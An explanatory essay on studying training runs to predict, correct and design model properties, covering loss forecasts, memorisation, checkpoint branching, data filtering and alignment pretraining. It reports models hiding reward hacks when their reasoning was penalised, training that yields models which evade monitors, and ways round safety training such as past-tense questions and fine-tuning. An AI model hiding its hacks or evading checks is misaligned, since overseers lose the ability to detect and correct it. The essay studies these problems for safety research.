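Google has published a case in which the suspected cause was a specific design error. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was a small existing one and was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

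During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, so the vocabulary alone was a misleading measure of whether the penalty had worked. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, and the model started with 100 hacks, then roughly 11 would have been silent and 89 mentioned. By the end there would have been about 126, with 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth, much less than one would infer from the drop in vocabulary.

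Google also had a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the design error probably caused the decline in mentions. Checkpoints from the penalised run alone could not have shown this. The evidence that the error also caused the increase in hacking is weaker, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote. With only one run of each kind, there is also no measure of how much results vary between identical runs.

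*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a design that could help with the noise. It tracks how often models hack and how often they admit it, over three training runs per environment, each with a different seed. After testing one checkpoint, the researchers next test the first later checkpoint where the reward has risen by a set amount. In one word-game environment, this gave 35 checkpoints in total. The rule concentrates testing where the reward is improving, so it could miss a period in which the reward stays flat but the model stops mentioning its hacks.

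Charnock and colleagues recount a similar error at another company, Anthropic. It found that a mistake in the setup of its reward signal had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Although this possible cause is known exactly, Anthropic would have to compare the run with one that lacked the mistake to learn what it did to the model.

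## What developers could change with this knowledge

Anthropic can avoid making the same mistake in its next run without knowing exactly how the mistake affected the last one. Biderman and colleagues hope that a science of training will let developers do much more, and they propose to measure progress by three abilities. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model before its run ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervention means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it. Design means choosing the properties first, then constructing a run that reliably produces them.

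Developers could gain any of these abilities without understanding much. They could predict results by extending a curve through past ones, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands. That may be enough for the next run. But once something changes, they can't tell whether the curve or recipe still applies, because they don't know why it worked.

### Predicting a property

Loss is the one property that developers forecast routinely. A common formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

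$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Developers fit the other five numbers to small runs and then calculate the loss of a large one. The forecast is also useful during the run, since a loss far from the predicted curve is an early sign that something has gone wrong. But the five numbers describe one recipe, and a new optimiser or data mixture may need new ones.

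Extending a trend over time is riskier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the old line by nine months would have forecast a drop of 0.02, while the new line gives 0.12.

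gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, applied two years of research at once and started scaling up again. If that is right, the break shows that a trend over release dates can fail when the recipe and the scale change together. It isn't evidence against formulas like Hoffmann's, which might have forecast the new models accurately, given a few small runs with the new recipe.

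Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict many of a model's properties. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all.

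This limits what companies could do with loss forecasts. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers would then shift effort from pretraining, whose results they can forecast, to a stage whose results they mostly can't.

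Memorisation is one of the better-studied properties after loss. Language models can store passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private. In 2023, a team led by Biderman tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise without training it to the end. Partly trained checkpoints of the large model gave better forecasts than smaller models that had finished training. That is plausible, because a checkpoint shares the finished model's size and initial weights as well as its data. Using checkpoints is also more expensive, since the developer has to pay for part of the large run first. Neither method was good enough, and the team still lists the question as open.

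Findings about memorisation are hard to combine into one rule. Models absorb text most readily about 10 to 20% of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that. Perhaps a network can't process language well enough to store a passage very early in training. Memorisation scores also spike at the end of training, and models gradually forget early text unless it comes up again. With a theory that combined spare capacity, language ability and competition from other data, developers could work out when it is safest to train on sensitive text.

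Accuracy alone is a poor test of this kind of forecast. If a model memorises 1% of the passages, a forecast that it will memorise none is right about 99% of them but finds none of the memorised ones. Researchers therefore have to report how many memorised passages the forecast missed and how many of its warnings were false.

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* asks something more basic, which is whether the recent movement of the weights predicts their next movement. For three Pythia models, it compares the last five 1,000-step updates with the movement over the next 5,000 steps. Suppose that a share $r$ of the length of that future movement points outside all the directions of the recent updates. Any forecast that only combines those directions then has a cosine similarity with the truth of at most

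$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

so if $r$ is 0.8, the best possible similarity is 0.6. The main weight matrices turned out to be largely unpredictable as a whole. Small groups of weights within them were predictable for a while, but which groups these were kept changing. Biases and normalisation parameters, which make up a tiny part of the network, were easier to predict. In image classifiers, the results also depended on the architecture and recipe.

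Developers probably can't extrapolate the weights of a half-trained language model to see what it will become, but they may still be able to forecast its behaviour. Loss is predictable even though the individual weights aren't, and other averages over the whole network might be too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether a few such quantities, with equations for how they change, could predict where a training run will end and whether it will recover from a disturbance.

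AISI would also like to forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, which nobody can do yet. In its call for proposals, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines asks the more modest question of whether measurements after a little post-training can predict reward hacking or the loss of safeguards after much more of it, and where such trends stop holding.

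To test a forecast of a safety property, a developer would have to write it down with an error range before the run, compare it with a simple guess such as "the same as the last model", and repeat the test after changing the training recipe. Where runs with different seeds split into separate groups, as in Zhao's experiments, the forecast should be a probability. Checking whether a "20% chance" is right takes dozens of runs, so researchers can only do it with small models.

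A theory should also predict results in settings it wasn't developed for. Biderman and colleagues suggest OpenFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, as a test case. OpenFold seems to learn the three dimensions of space one after another, and its early predictions look like the best possible flattened versions of its final ones. This resembles the order of learning in Saxe's linear networks, but it is unclear whether any existing theory of simplicity bias would have predicted it.

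### What to do at a bad checkpoint

Suppose a pretraining run is 60% complete, and the model deceives users more often in a test than it did at the 50% checkpoint. The developer should first repeat the test with new prompts, because testing 150 checkpoints for 20 traits, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, will produce about 30 false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

If the increase is real, the developer could still continue training. Some failures go away on their own, as the dip in Pythia's name-completion accuracy did. The curve so far can't show that this one will, so the evidence has to come from other complete runs, ideally with the same recipe, in which the trait appeared and then faded. Waiting is more dangerous in reinforcement learning, because a model that has begun to use a strategy gets more practice at it.

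Rolling back to the 50% checkpoint and continuing with reshuffled data helps only if the trait arose by chance after that point. To find out, the developer can train several branches from 50% to 60%, each a tenth of a full run. If the trait comes back in all of them, rolling back is pointless without some other change. If it comes back in none of them, the developer can continue from one of the clean branches, but can't be confident that the trait is rare. When a trait has probability $p$ of appearing in each branch, the chance that $n$ branches all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Even a trait that appears in 45% of branches would be absent from all five of five branches about 5% of the time.

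Changing the data makes sense if branches trained without the suspect documents lack the trait and otherwise similar branches trained with them have it. To decide whether to restart from an earlier checkpoint as well, the developer could train on the new data from both the 50% and the 60% checkpoints. If the two models end up alike, going back to 50% only wasted a tenth of a run. If the trait persists only in the model that started from 60%, the original data between 50% and 60% had an effect that the new data doesn't undo.

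Clear evidence for changing the optimiser or the learning rate is harder to get. A lower learning rate can reduce a trait by making the model learn less of everything, so the developer should compare branches at the same loss as well as at the same step. A new optimiser may not be able to use Adam's running averages, in which case the switch itself disturbs the run. To show how much of the effect comes from this disturbance, the developer should also run branches that keep Adam but reset its averages.

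(Early stopping, which often avoided emergent misalignment in short fine-tuning runs, is no remedy here, because it would leave a half-trained model.)

Later training may erase a correction that works at first. The experiments with random labels showed that this depends on the training recipe, so the developer has to test the correction again after every later stage, including post-training.

The correction may also hide the trait from the test without removing it. Training can change the behavior the test measures more than the trait itself, as when Google's accidental penalty reduced talk of shortcuts more than it reduced shortcuts. Choosing the branch with the best score can also make a correction look effective when it isn't. If a developer trains 20 equally deceptive branches and the test has a random error of 3 points, the best-scoring branch will look about 5.6 points better than average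 by luck. The developer therefore needs a second test that wasn't used to choose the correction. Some of its prompts should resemble the suspect data, since those are where conditional misalignment shows up.

Developers can't yet recognise the right moment to act. AISI asks whether a single intervention at a critical moment is enough, or whether developers need continuous feedback control, measuring and adjusting a run throughout training. It also calls for early-warning systems for abrupt changes, and for a map of which abilities have critical periods, as vision does in animals, and which a model can acquire at any time. Researchers could easily test a warning system on recorded training runs by stopping each record before the change, then counting how many warnings came early enough to use and how many were false.

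Changing the run every time the monitor gives a warning, rather than intervening once, creates many chances to produce a model that still has the problem but doesn't trigger the monitor. Some measurements should therefore never be used to adjust training.

### What to keep from a run

AISI also asks what minimal logging would let researchers detect, after the fact, that a model had developed its own optimisation process with an objective different from the one in training, and whether they could reconstruct that objective from the history of checkpoints, gradients and data. These questions are still unanswered, but some of the logging requirements follow from how training works.

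To examine an arbitrary step, researchers must replay the run from the last full checkpoint before it, so they must log everything an exact rerun needs. With $k$ evenly spaced checkpoints, reaching any step takes at most $1/k$ of the full run's compute. For 154 checkpoints, the maximum is 0.65% and the average is half that. Doubling the number of checkpoints would halve the replay compute but double the storage.

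In reinforcement learning, the record should also contain the model's attempts and their rewards, because a slightly different rerun would produce other attempts. This may be the hardest part of the log to recreate, though it may also take the least effort to keep.

Where rounding differences prevent an exact replay of training, a developer could still record small summaries of the weights and activations at every step. However, the developer would have to choose the summaries before knowing what to look for. Saved checkpoints avoid this problem because researchers can analyze them with methods developed later.

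### Designing a run by removing data

The clearest design successes so far come from choosing the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether filtering that data could keep a model from learning about biological weapons. It used a public set of questions about related but harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version had a small classifier review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model saw the same amount.

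Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original four-option questions right, so a model could beat chance without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they had the models score each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not appear to decline.

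The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the filtered material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as existing post-training defences do. One such defence, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations behind unwanted knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but did not bring back the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

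Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but every defence failed when fine-tuning was combined with helpful documents. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker, but they expect good training text on dangerous topics to be harder to get than computing power.

They also mixed documents rewritten to include false biology into the last stage of pretraining, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to recover. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

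### Designing a run by adding data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to shape a tendency instead of removing knowledge. They suspected that a model learns how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI, much of which is about AI misbehaving. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most of the text about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added about 1% invented documents to the ordinary data, such as news articles and stories about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

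The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers wrote documents to match the scenarios based on articles, but none to match those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model, prompted as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
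| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the bottom two rows. Both models were trained on about the same amount of invented text about AIs in similar situations, and the main difference was what the AIs in the text chose. The last model's good result on the textbook scenarios also suggests that it didn't just memorise the right answers.

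The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse is much weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the move from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had a weaker preference rather than a bad one. Tice and colleagues also trained only one seed per condition, and their error bars reflect different wordings of the prompt, not variation between training runs. That variation might explain a rise of 6 points, though it would hardly matter for a drop from 45% to 9%.

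The benefit lasted through later training. Both models received the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When given a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, and the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. A further 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning, on Python code and multiple-choice questions, changed little. But the good examples did not protect the model from emergent misalignment, and the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that leading companies use.

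Developers may not be able to predict a finished model's alignment from its pretraining checkpoint. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was slightly more misaligned than the ordinary one before post-training, but less misaligned afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Two further experiments were in effect branches from a saved checkpoint. In one, the researchers added the good documents only in about the last tenth of base training, and in the other, only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. In base models, adding the documents late had a larger effect than adding them throughout. After post-training, the model trained with good documents throughout made slightly fewer misaligned choices than the one given them only at the very end (13.2% against 15.2%). The late versions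 lost less general ability. Both averaged 47% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49% for the ordinary model and 45% for the one with good documents throughout.

Removing documents worked well for knowledge but only partly for a tendency. Adding documents worked for a tendency but failed for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation for the removal results. They suggest that a filter can remove the source of a precise fact because the fact comes from a small number of documents. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. They cite earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but no single experiment has yet compared both methods on both kinds of property.

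### Matching the lever to the cause

Developers have a different lever for each kind of cause, and each lever calls for its own evidence:

| Cause | What developers can change | Evidence to look for first |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and other chance | Train several copies and keep a good one, or use a recipe that depends less on the start | The trait varies between seeds by more than the test's own error |
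| Content of the data | Remove, rewrite or add documents | The trait differs between branches with and without them |
| Order of the data | Move one kind of text earlier or later | The trait differs between runs on the same documents in different orders |
| Recipe, including rewards | Change the optimiser, schedule, architecture or scoring rule | The trait differs between runs that differ only in that choice |

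Choosing among random seeds is a poor way to shape a large model's properties, because developers must pay for several training runs and use only one. It can also mislead them, because many apparent differences in social bias between seeds came from tests with too few questions.

Inductive bias has no row because developers can change it only through the recipe, but they can also add data that rules out the solution they don't want. If a classifier relies on colour when it should go by shape, adding images in which the two conflict will raise the loss of the colour solution, regardless of the optimiser's bias. This works only if the developers have thought of the unwanted solution. When a trait needs two causes together, removing either one is enough to prevent it, so developers can remove whichever is easier without settling which is more responsible.

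AISI asks whether this process could run in reverse. Its "data distribution compiler" would take a description of the desired model and work out the training data that produces it. This is still far off, as an example from Biderman and colleagues shows. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match official statistics. Using the same shares in the training images doesn't achieve this, because models can amplify an imbalance, and no known training method achieves it reliably.

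A compiler would also have to handle combinations of data. AISI asks how to predict behaviours that appear only when a model trains on two kinds of data together, and how much a behaviour varies with the order of the data. Ten blocks of data have 3,628,800 possible orders, but researchers could estimate the behaviour's standard deviation across orders to within roughly a quarter by training on ten random orders from the same initial weights. A small standard deviation still wouldn't rule out a rare order with an unusual result, which an attacker could choose deliberately or a developer could use by chance.

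### Objections to the programme

Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000. Five seeds for each of their four main conditions would have cost $700,000, for models far behind the best ones. No company will repeat its largest pretraining run twenty times to explain one behavior. But not every experiment needs a whole run. The extra billion tokens at the end of training were a tiny fraction of the total, so they could have afforded several seeds of that experiment, even repeating the post-training each time. Experiments on causes that act early in training can't save money this way.

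Researchers could study only small models, but the results may not apply to large ones. Tice and colleagues' models can choose between two described actions, but they can't carry out a long task in which deception would help them. The evidence on whether results carry over is tentative and mixed. The timing formula for induction heads held for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, while training on insecure code has had no consistent effect on models with around 7 billion. A single result from a small model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about large ones. The case is stronger if the effect is about equally strong at several model sizes, although something new could still appear in models larger than those tested.

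Developers may also change their training recipes before anyone understands the old ones. By the time researchers can explain Adam well, developers may have moved to Muon. Biderman and colleagues would reply that this is a reason to look for causes, since a curve fitted to old runs can't account for a new optimiser. I find this only half convincing, because several of the best existing theories are also specific to one optimiser.

 

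Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 call for research proposals, favors thorough experiments on current models over theory wherever experiments can answer the question. It calls for theory on questions that experiments can't answer, such as what a model would do on every possible input, and asks theorists to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims.

Some people expect AI systems to take over the research and find better training methods by running experiments whose logic no human follows. Biderman and colleagues object that this would produce better models faster without showing anyone how those models will fail. This objection is fair if the automated search only optimises a score. But an AI system could also run the branches and controls that human researchers don't have time for, and people could check the results.

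The most serious objection is that post-training may be good enough. It takes little compute, developers can repeat it whenever they find a problem, and for some problems it still works better. Tice and colleagues describe inoculation prompting and similar methods applied late in training as the best available defences against emergent misalignment, which their own pretraining method did not prevent.

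Biderman and colleagues counter that safety training fails easily. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it, and users can get around it by asking a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. A patch can also remove a useful ability. After Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google eventually turned off the product's recognition of primates, and more than a decade later it still can't identify a gorilla.

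How much this matters depends partly on who controls the model after its release. A company that keeps the weights private can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and keep patching the model. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away, and the company can't recall the copies. Leaving material out of pretraining may therefore be the most durable protection for open models.
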